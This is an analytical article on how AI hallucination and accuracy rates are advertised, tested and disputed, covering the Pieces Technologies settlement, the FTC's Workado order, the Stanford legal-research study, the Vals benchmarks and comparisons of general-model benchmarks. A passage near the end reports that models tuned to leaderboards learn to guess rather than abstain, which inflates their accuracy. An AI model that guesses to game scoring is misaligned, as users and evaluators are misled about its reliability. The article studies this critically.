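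By the time of the settlement, Pieces was advertising a rate below 0.001% for hallucinations it called critical and below 1 in 100,000 for those it called severe. The two limits are equal, so if every critical error is also severe, the first claim follows from the second.

The new limit was one hundredth of the 2023 limit, and the company's announcements do not explain the change. Pieces Technologies (2024) announced funding eight days before the settlement. That announcement gave a new total of 5.4 million summaries but no error rate.

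### How Pieces counted errors

A company spokesperson described the method to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. Pieces selects summaries at random. A second AI system, which the company calls adversarial, compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews each flagged summary, corrects any severe errors and comments on the changes.

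This is a reasonable way to find errors, but in the process described, no physician reads the summaries that the second system passes. If that system misses half of the severe errors, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 means a true rate of 1 in 50,000. It might well miss some kinds of error consistently. For example, both systems could misread a discontinued prescription as a current one.

Under the rule of three, supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. The table applies the same rule to each rate that Pieces claimed or aimed for.

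| Claimed limit | Most severe errors it allows in 5.4 million summaries | Checked summaries needed, with no severe error found | Number needed if the check misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (claimed in 2023) | 5,400 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.001% (claimed by 2024) | 54 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 1 million (goal in 2023) | 5 | 3 million | 6 million |

Pieces had produced enough summaries to check 300,000 of them. If the sample contained one severe error, the required number would rise to about 474,000, still less than a tenth of the total.

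Checking all 300,000 summaries by hand would be impractical. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a well-trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. At that pace, checking Pieces's summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. The summaries in the study were different and may have been longer, but even at five minutes each, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours. Pieces therefore had good reason to use an automated check. But the advertised rate is only as accurate as that check, so a buyer needs to know how many severe errors it misses.

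Pieces could measure this by planting known errors in summaries and counting how many the second system flags, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Having physicians read a sample of the unflagged summaries would help less, because finding no errors in 3,000 summaries would support only an upper limit of 0.1%, the claim from 2023.

The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries per patient. If the software misreads something in one patient's record, the error may reappear in that patient's next several summaries. As a result, 300,000 summaries of about 21,600 patients are weaker evidence than 300,000 summaries of different patients.

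### What counted as severe

Pieces sorted hallucinations by severity using its own system. The company said that the system had taken several years to build and that no industry-wide classification existed for summaries of hospital care (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, 2024). That is a fair defence against the charge of ignoring a standard, but it also means that a hospital could not interpret the advertised rate without the company's definitions.

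Other vendors have published such definitions. Abridge, which also sells AI software for medical notes, classes an unsupported claim as "major" if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. People can disagree about where that line falls, but a hospital can give the definition to its own doctors and see whether they would count the same errors.

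The definition of "severe" can greatly change the rate. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. The paper reports that they found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those significant, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about one sentence in 155. This rate can't be applied to Pieces, because the study used different software in 18 experimental configurations and counted sentences instead of summaries. Still, one in 155 sentences is far higher than one in 100,000 summaries, and a buyer would want to know how much of the gap comes from better software and how much from a narrower definition of "severe".

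A hallucination rate normally doesn't count omissions either. A summary that omits a blood thinner contains no false statement, but it can be as dangerous as one that invents a drug. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice their hallucination rate. Missing details were also the main concern in a hospital study that epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises.

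That study also shows why a hospital could not easily check Pieces' figure. Doctors in the study used an AI drafting tool across 384 discharges and gave feedback on inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions in 100 of the summaries (Stanford University, 2026). Such feedback is useful for learning which problems are common. But even if none of the 100 summaries contained a severe hallucination, that would support only a rate below 3%, which is 3,000 times the limit Pieces advertised.

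### The Texas agreement

Pieces and the attorney general ended the investigation with an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written undertaking that avoids a trial. According to Healthcare Dive, if Pieces uses an accuracy metric in its marketing, it must disclose how it defined and calculated the metric. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products, notify its directors and employees of the agreement, and submit to compliance monitoring. The agreement lets Pieces bring in an independent auditor to assess its products' performance but does not require it to. The terms last five years, and Pieces can ask to end them after one.

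Pieces paid no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the state's consumer-protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces must disclose its methods only if it advertises a rate. This duty is narrower than the one GlaxoSmithKline accepted in 2004, which required the company to post its trial results whether or not it advertised them.

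Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that, in the agreement, the company denied wrongdoing and denied having misrepresented its hallucination rate. Pieces also accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement in the press release, where the office said that the company's claims had put the public interest at risk. Pieces replied that the agreement does not mention product safety and that there was no evidence of such a risk.

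The public cannot judge who was right about the rate, because neither Pieces nor the attorney general has published:

- the definitions of "critical" and "severe";
- the number of summaries that Pieces sampled, the period they covered and the software versions that produced them;
- the number that the adversarial AI flagged, and how many of those physicians confirmed as severe errors;
- any measurement of how many severe errors the adversarial AI missed;
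- the attorney general's grounds for calling the rates inaccurate, or an alternative estimate.

The investigators may have seen much of this. The spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces had given the investigators an interview and "extensive" documentation of its classification system, supporting evidence and calculations. The attorney general's office did not answer the site's questions about how it had investigated. "Likely inaccurate" could mean that the investigators recalculated the rate and got a higher one, or that they thought the evidence was too weak for such a strong claim. A hospital would want to know which, because a higher recalculated rate would mean that the product made more severe errors than advertised, while weak evidence would leave the true rate unknown.

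### Workado's 98%

In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, dealt with a claim much easier to test. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), tests showed that the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. The agency alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

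Chris Mufarrige, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said in the agency's press release that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is true of the AI-written texts, but the 53% does not include human-written ones. If the tool had recognised every human text correctly, its accuracy on an even mixture of the two would have been about 76%. That is still far below 98%, and a customer trying to catch AI-written copy would miss nearly half of it.

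The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 prohibits Workado from making or repeating claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, so it cannot rely indefinitely on an old test. The evidence must come from tests that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The order lasts 20 years and imposes no fine. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

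The record-keeping rules cover much of what an outsider would need to check a hallucination rate. Workado must keep its test protocols and any changes to them, the test data, the statistical analyses, and its reasons for thinking the data suited the product's expected use. It must document how it kept test material out of the training data. It must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on an advertised claim, so a company under the same rules could not lawfully run five tests, advertise the best and delete the other four.

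But the order gives the public no right to see these records. The FTC's analysis described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the final order nor the draft *Decision and Order* that the FTC issued in April 2025 includes that duty, though both refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Workado must email its customers about the settlement, but it can withhold the evidence for any new claim unless the FTC asks for it.

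Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require Workado to submit its detector for independent testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the company to publish the accuracy of its detection tools on its website. The FTC declined, replying that its order already required sufficient evidence, which could include independent tests.

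### What an investigation can establish

Pieces' rate is harder to check than Workado's 98% claim because checking it requires confidential patient records and people qualified to read them. Anyone with access to Workado's detector could have tested that claim in an afternoon, using text generated by a chatbot. If a tool is 98% accurate on AI-written text, the chance that it misclassifies five or more of ten independent samples is less than one in a million, so ten texts could have been enough to refute the claim.

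Even so, disproving a very low rate can take far less work than confirming it. If the true rate of severe hallucinations were 0.1%, physicians who carefully checked 3,000 random summaries would find about three on average. If the advertised rate were correct, the chance of finding two or more would be below one in a thousand. An investigator with access to the records could check that many. But if the true rate were 2 in 100,000, double the advertised limit, the investigator would need to check hundreds of thousands of summaries to show that it exceeded the limit.

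A regulator can challenge an error-rate claim without finding out the true rate. The FTC charged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated when the company made it. To test whether a claim was unsubstantiated, a regulator can ask the company for the evidence it had at the time. If that evidence is inadequate, the claim was unlawful even if it later turns out to be correct. This test is more practical for rates as low as the one Pieces advertised, because the regulator could ask for the 300,000 checked summaries and the adversarial AI's miss rate, and would need to recheck only a sample.

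Neither settlement gave customers a verified error rate to use instead, and no court examined the evidence in public. Investigations are also slow compared with how quickly software spreads. Pieces went live around the start of 2023, and hospitals had been relying on its summaries for about 20 months when the attorney general announced the agreement.

Enforcement may also lead companies to publish less. In 2025 Smarter Technologies, which sells billing and documentation software to hospitals, bought Pieces. Smarter Technologies (2025) announced that Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million clinical documents and that a new combined product would ensure "every note is accurate, compliant, and optimized for reimbursement". The announcement included no hallucination rate, so hospitals had no metric whose definition and method they could ask to see.

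## Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucinations

Pieces Technologies advertised a very low hallucination rate for its hospital software. LexisNexis, which together with its rival Westlaw has long dominated American legal research, advertised legal citations with no hallucinations at all. Outsiders could test this claim more easily than Pieces's, because anyone with legal training can compare an answer about the law with published cases and statutes. But they needed access to the products, and the companies decided who got it.

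### What the companies promised

LexisNexis opened its AI research tool, Lexis+ AI, to all US customers in October 2023. LawSites' *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) reports that the company promised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, a post on the company's website, promised that they would be "100% hallucination-free" and added that "our promise is not perfection".

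A linked citation opens the source in the LexisNexis database when clicked. Read literally, the promise means only that the source exists. The answer could still misdescribe the case or rely on one that a higher court has overturned.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made looser claims. One executive said in 2023 that the company avoids hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, said in a podcast interview in February 2024 that looking up sources "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". He then talked about made-up case names and statutes, so by hallucinations he probably meant only invented sources. But a Thomson Reuters press release had defined hallucinations as plausible responses that are "completely false", which covers much more.

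### Looking up cases before answering

Both companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation. Their tools search a legal database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then give the question and those documents to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. If a lawyer asks when a court decided an obscure case, a model working from memory may produce a plausible but wrong year. With retrieval, it can read the year in the case record.

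Giving the model real cases found by a search should prevent most invented ones, but it does less to prevent other errors. Search systems mostly match wording, and a passage with the right words may come from another state, from an overturned decision, or from the part of a judgment that sets out the losing side's argument. The model can also misread a relevant passage.

Lexis+ AI made several of these mistakes when researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case from a federal court in Virginia, but a different judge had written the opinion, which was unpublished and hardly ever cited by courts. The citation was "hallucination-free" only in the sense that the case exists.

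### The Stanford test

The Wilgarten question comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of whom worked at Stanford University. They first posted it in May 2024 and describe it as the first preregistered evaluation of AI legal research tools. On 22 March 2024 they deposited 202 queries in a public registry. Over the next month they put the queries to Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, which had to answer without looking anything up. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

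The queries were of four types:

- 80 were general research questions, including bar exam questions and requests to state a well-known rule.
- 70 concerned law that varies between courts or had recently changed.
- 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false statement, even an immaterial one, or if it cited a source that did not support what the tool said. They included unsupported citations because, if only invented sources counted, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be considered free of hallucinations. They classed a response as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citing anything.

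The percentages below come from the counts they published for each kind of query.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, all 202 queries | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
| General research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Varying or changing law | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Simple facts | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |
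| Incomplete, all queries | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Accurate, all queries | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, 17%, but only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a full answer. Excluding incomplete responses, the rates are 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool, 46% for Ask Practical Law AI and 47% for GPT-4. By that measure, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were barely more reliable than GPT-4, a general chatbot with no access to a law library.

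Even that comparison may favor the legal products. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would resemble those of the legal tools. That instruction makes a model less likely to express uncertainty, and probably raised GPT-4's hallucination rate.

Part of the difference in hallucination rates between Westlaw's tool and Lexis+ AI comes from the length of their answers. Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If errors were spread evenly through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its rate from 17% to about 25%, closing roughly half of the gap.

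The two tools also tended to fail at different steps. Magesh and colleagues judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 20% of those by Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant case but misreported it, an error that better search would not have fixed. In several instances it stated the opposite of what the court had decided.

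### How far to trust the grading

Magesh and colleagues graded every response by hand, because they did not think a language model could reliably tell a court's decision from the surrounding discussion. Three people split the grading. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and had not seen the earlier grades, regraded a random sample of 48 responses and agreed on 41 of them, or 85.4%.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between graders, corrects for this:

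kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which is good for such difficult material and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of responses. Still, disagreement on one response in seven is considerable when the rate being measured is 17%, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

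The number of queries also limits precision. The 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and 26% to 39% for Westlaw's tool. Both ranges are far from zero, and they do not overlap, so the difference between the tools is unlikely to be due to the particular questions the researchers wrote.

### The dispute over access

For the first version of the study, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to it. Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of how-to guides, templates and articles, not cases and statutes.

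Critics called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" remark was about the Westlaw product, which the researchers had not tested. In one of the researchers' examples, Ask Practical Law AI accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's tool the same question, and it correctly answered that she had not dissented.

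Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not built for. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the refusals illustrated "a core point of the study", the lack of transparency in legal AI. The company announced in a statement, reproduced in *New Findings* (Price, 2024), that it had now given the researchers access to the right tool.

LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that Westlaw's AI, the right tool to test, hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI. It gave more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI, so the critics were right that the first version of the study had understated what Thomson Reuters could offer. But Lambert's single question had been a poor guide to how often the tool would be wrong.

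LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had never contacted the company, that they had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination", and that the company's own analysis indicated a much lower rate. He also said that an upgrade in late April, after the tests, addressed many of the problems. All of this may be true, but LexisNexis did not publish its analysis. It did advertise the part of the study that favoured it, telling customers in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

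In a longer reply published by Thomson Reuters, Dahn wrote that the company had tested AI-Assisted Research on hundreds of real questions and found it about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford researchers found a higher error rate because they asked types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

At 90% accuracy, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" hallucinations unless "hallucination" means only an invented source. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later recommended replacing the word with "errors" or "inaccuracies", because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication. Those terms would be clearer, but the change would have been more useful to customers before the company told them that it avoided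 hallucinations.

Unusual questions probably don't explain the whole gap between 90% accuracy and the 42% the researchers measured. Excluding the false-premise queries, the most obvious possible explanation, slightly raises the hallucination rate of Westlaw's tool, to 34%. On 20 plain requests to state an established rule, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, the tool hallucinated nine times and Lexis+ AI never did. If Westlaw's tool were 90% accurate on such questions, the chance of nine or more errors in 20 would be below one in 10,000.

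Different grading rules may explain more. A lawyer who sees one immaterial error in a 350-word answer might well call the answer accurate, while Magesh and colleagues would call it hallucinated. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can check this, because its reply includes neither the questions nor the grading instructions.

### What registering the queries settled

Magesh and colleagues had deposited their queries in March, so they could not drop the ones that the tools answered well or write new ones in May to embarrass a company that had just criticised them. They tested Westlaw's tool on the same questions as its competitors.

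The researchers did edit some queries after registration, as their plan allowed, and listed 15 of them. Most were trivial. Ten changed phrases like "the Southern District of Indiana" to make clear that the question was about a federal court. Leaving out the edited queries lowers the hallucination rate of each legal tool by one or two percentage points and GPT-4's by four. Because the researchers disclosed the edits, readers can judge whether that difference matters.

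The researchers also released queries, responses and grades, so a vendor could dispute a grade by pointing to the response. They held back a random half of the dataset so that future models could not memorise it.

The researchers chose the queries to be challenging, and preregistering them did not make them typical of a lawyer's work. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) made this criticism, while accepting that the researchers had not cherry-picked their results.

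Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates do not estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the companies' marketing implied, and hard questions are a fair test of that. A few hallucinations are enough to disprove a claim that a tool never hallucinates. Testing a claim of 90% accuracy on customers' questions would instead require a representative sample of those questions, and only the companies know what their customers ask.

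Customers are badly placed to measure these tools' error rates themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested one AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work.

### The Vals reports and the right to withdraw

Dahn's reply had called for outside benchmarks, and Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published two in 2025. The first appeared in its *Industry Reports* in February. Law firms supplied more than 500 sample tasks with reference answers, and a language model graded the products' responses against those answers. Vals also hired lawyers to do the same tasks without AI and without knowing that it was a test.

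Vals tested only products whose makers agreed, and it let each company withdraw from any task before publication. The table shows the percentage scores, with a dash where a company had not entered. Redlining means marking changes to a contract, and EDGAR is the US database of company filings.

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey | Oliver (Vecflow) | Lexis+ AI |
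|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 | withdrew |
| Questions about documents | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 | withdrew |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 | withdrew |
| Redlining | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 65.0 | – | – |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2 | 78.0 | withdrew | 80.2 | 66.9 | – |
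| EDGAR research | 70.1 | – | – | withdrew | 55.2 | – |

LexisNexis withdrew from the study after Vals had written the report. It told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025) that a significant product upgrade had made the analysis out of date and inaccurate. That may be true, but every company in this market keeps upgrading its products, and the withdrawn scores would still have described software that law firms had been using.

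Harvey ranks first or second among the AI tools in every task where it has a score. It withdrew from one task, on which the only remaining AI tool scored 15 points below the lawyers. Harvey may have done badly on that task or may have left for an unrelated reason, and a buyer can't tell which.

The first report did not cover legal research, the task for which LexisNexis had promised hallucination-free citations. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports a separate test of legal research, conducted in July 2025. Law firms wrote 200 questions to represent everyday work, which addresses the main weakness of the Stanford queries. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

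Three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, against 69% for lawyers working without AI. On accuracy alone, the specialist products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT, but they scored an average of six points higher on sources. All but one of the participants did much worse on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

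None of these figures is a hallucination rate. They also can't show whether legal AI has improved since the Stanford test, because that test used different products, questions and grading rules. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

The largest legal research companies are missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published.

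Letting companies withdraw makes the published scores look better than the full set, much as antidepressants looked more effective because drug companies left some trials unpublished. Suppose ten products each have a true accuracy of 75%, and each answers 200 questions. Luck will typically move their scores up or down by about three points. If every company with a score below 75% withdraws, the published average will be a little over 77%, although no product's true accuracy is above 75%. If some products really are worse than others, the bias will be larger, because the worst ones are the most likely to be withdrawn.

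Withdrawals weaken the comparison with lawyers most, because an AI company can remove a poor result, while the lawyers' score is published however badly they do. The finding that AI products outperform lawyers therefore applies only to the products whose makers allowed publication.

Vals had a practical reason to let companies withdraw. A large test depends on their cooperation, since LexisNexis's terms of service, for example, prohibit automated access, and some companies would probably refuse to take part if they could not leave. Vals could keep much of the benefit by requiring companies to decide before anyone has seen a score. It could also name every company that withdraws later. The first report named them for each task, so readers could at least see which results were missing. The second states only that companies that had earlier signed up for legal research "chose not to be included".

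Companies that stayed in the benchmark can use their competitors' absence in their marketing. Alexi (2025) announced that the benchmark had validated its performance and noted that many well-known competitors had chosen not to participate.

### What has changed since

LexisNexis has dropped the phrase that Magesh and colleagues set out to test. In April 2025, Wellen's (2024) post still promised "100% hallucination-free" citations. By January 2026, the company had retitled it *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* and instead promised that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The post still has its original date of 3 May 2024 and does not mention the change. The new wording is harder to test. An outsider can check whether a cited case exists, but "reliable" could mean that the case exists, that it is still good law or that it supports the answer.

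LexisNexis's guidance to users has become more cautious. It now tells them to trust only linked citations and to verify each one before using it in a court filing or in advice to a client (LexisNexis, 2025).

The products have changed too. Thomson Reuters now sells CoCounsel Legal and LexisNexis sells Lexis+ with Protégé, according to Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a Thomson Reuters marketing page that describes the company's standard as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the Stanford study with caution because it tested what appear to be older versions. That is sensible, and the rates of 17% and 33% should not be quoted as rates for today's tools. But both companies could have had newer versions tested in the 2025 Vals study of legal research, and they did not take part.

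Lawyers also have more products to choose from. In October 2026, Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant, becoming the fourth major AI company in five months to build a range of legal tools (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). The legal scores that Vals AI published that autumn are for the underlying models. In its *LegalBench* table of 1 October 2026, the best model scored 88.56% on a set of legal reasoning tasks. Most of those tasks supply the text the model must analyse, so a high score does not show whether a research product built on the model will find the right case.

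## The same models under different hallucination tests

Buyers of legal research tools had few tests to go by, and the largest vendors did not take part in the latest one. There are many tests of general-purpose models, but a model's published hallucination rate can be more than fifty times as high on one test as on another, even if neither tester made a mistake.

Rates that look alike can also measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not answer correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a launch announcement from September 2026, lists 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", which appears to count misleading claims the model makes about its own abilities. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from 2025,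 shows that 4.5% of the claims in GPT-5's answers to ChatGPT users' prompts were false.

GPT-5 is old by now, but there are published results for it on many tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests it on its own benchmark and quotes its results on two older ones, LongFact and SimpleQA. AIgazine, a news site, reports a second set of OpenAI figures for GPT-5, published with the later GPT-5.2. All the results below are for GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, except the LongFact figure, which is for the GPT-5 family.

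| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Write long answers on well-documented topics, without web search | About 1% of claims false |
| OpenAI's prompts, GPT-5.2 release | Answer prompts like those of ChatGPT users | 1.1% of claims false |
| OpenAI's prompts, GPT-5 release | Answer ChatGPT users' prompts, with web search | 4.5% of claims false |
| SimpleQA | Answer short factual questions, with web search | 4.9% of questions not answered correctly |
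| AA-Omniscience | Answer specialist questions, without web search | 49% of questions answered wrongly |
| HalluHard | Answer detailed questions over several turns, mostly with citations, without web search | 65% hallucinated |

### Three rankings from one set of answers

AA-Omniscience is a quiz by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to generate 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy.

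The hallucination rate on this quiz covers only the questions that a model did not get fully right. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, the percentage answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. These three figures are enough to work out what a model did with the whole quiz.

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is about 69%, because it gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions in every hundred that it did not get right. Anyone who read 69% as the share of its answers that are false would overestimate that share about threefold.

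| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% | below 50% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% | 2–4% |
| Partly correct or abstained | 10% | 37% | about half or more |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 | 46 or lower |

The limits for Argon follow from its net score not being among the three best. It gives so few wrong answers that an accuracy of 50% would have put it there. However, it leaves about half of the quiz or more without a full answer.

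Fable has the highest published accuracy, Argon the lowest hallucination rate and Carbon the highest net score. Which is best for a particular user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score assumes that the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one. If the harm is less than about half the benefit, Fable is a better choice than Carbon. If it is three times the benefit, as it easily could be in a hospital, Fable's score drops to about 2 and Carbon's to about 45.

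Headlines about this benchmark tend to use only the hallucination rate. On the older version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57%, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded at the time. The newsletter writer karozieminski had to explain to readers that this did not mean the model was wrong 86% of the time. It was wrong on about 37% of questions, which is still a lot. The 86% rate means that when GPT-5.5 lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

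Another weakness is that the scoring has no category for hedged answers, so a sensible hedge gets the same mark as a bluff. Memorisation is a possible flaw, but it seems not to matter much. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the questions Artificial Analysis has made public than on those it keeps private. If models had learned the public answers in training, they should have scored higher on the public questions.

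### Why models guess

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student guessing on a hard exam. Most AI benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for a wrong answer. Developers tune their models to do well on these benchmarks, so the models learn to guess.

Suppose a model abstains on 400 of 1,000 questions and would guess one in five of those correctly. If it guessed on all 400, it would give 80 more correct answers and 320 more wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise by eight percentage points, which could move it up several places on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

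Results from Fan and colleagues fit this account. They asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure paintings and research papers and some about invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, so a guess has a chance of being right, while an invented paper leaves none. A model's published hallucination rate will therefore probably look better on a test of invented items than on a test of obscure facts.

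Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem, because the accuracy benchmarks that dominate leaderboards would still reward guessing. They want the makers of those benchmarks to change the scoring. Artificial Analysis has begun to do this. According to Raschka, whose website compares models, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's main index, and avoiding hallucinations on it makes up 5%. With those weights, Carbon earns about 10 of the 15 points and Fable about 8, so Fable's extra correct answers do not make up for its wrong ones. Artificial Analysis has also changed a benchmark of legal work that it runs with the AI company Harvey. A document that meets every other requirement now gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

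*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two proposed causes of hallucination besides scoring. One is that developers train models on human ratings, and people prefer answers that agree with them. The other is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. If the proof is right, developers should aim to manage and disclose errors instead of promising to eliminate them. But the proof covers all possible inputs and sets no minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask, so it doesn't justify a high error rate on those questions.

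### OpenAI's own prompts

OpenAI has published hallucination rates for its models on several sets of prompts, and its figures for GPT-5 differ even on similar prompts. At release, GPT-5's rates were 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. According to AIgazine, the GPT-5.2 system card puts GPT-5's rates at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. A better version of the model would not easily explain why the rate per claim fell by about three quarters while the rate per response rose by about half. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits answers into claims.

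Comparisons within one card are safer, but they depend on which older model the developer chooses as the baseline.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
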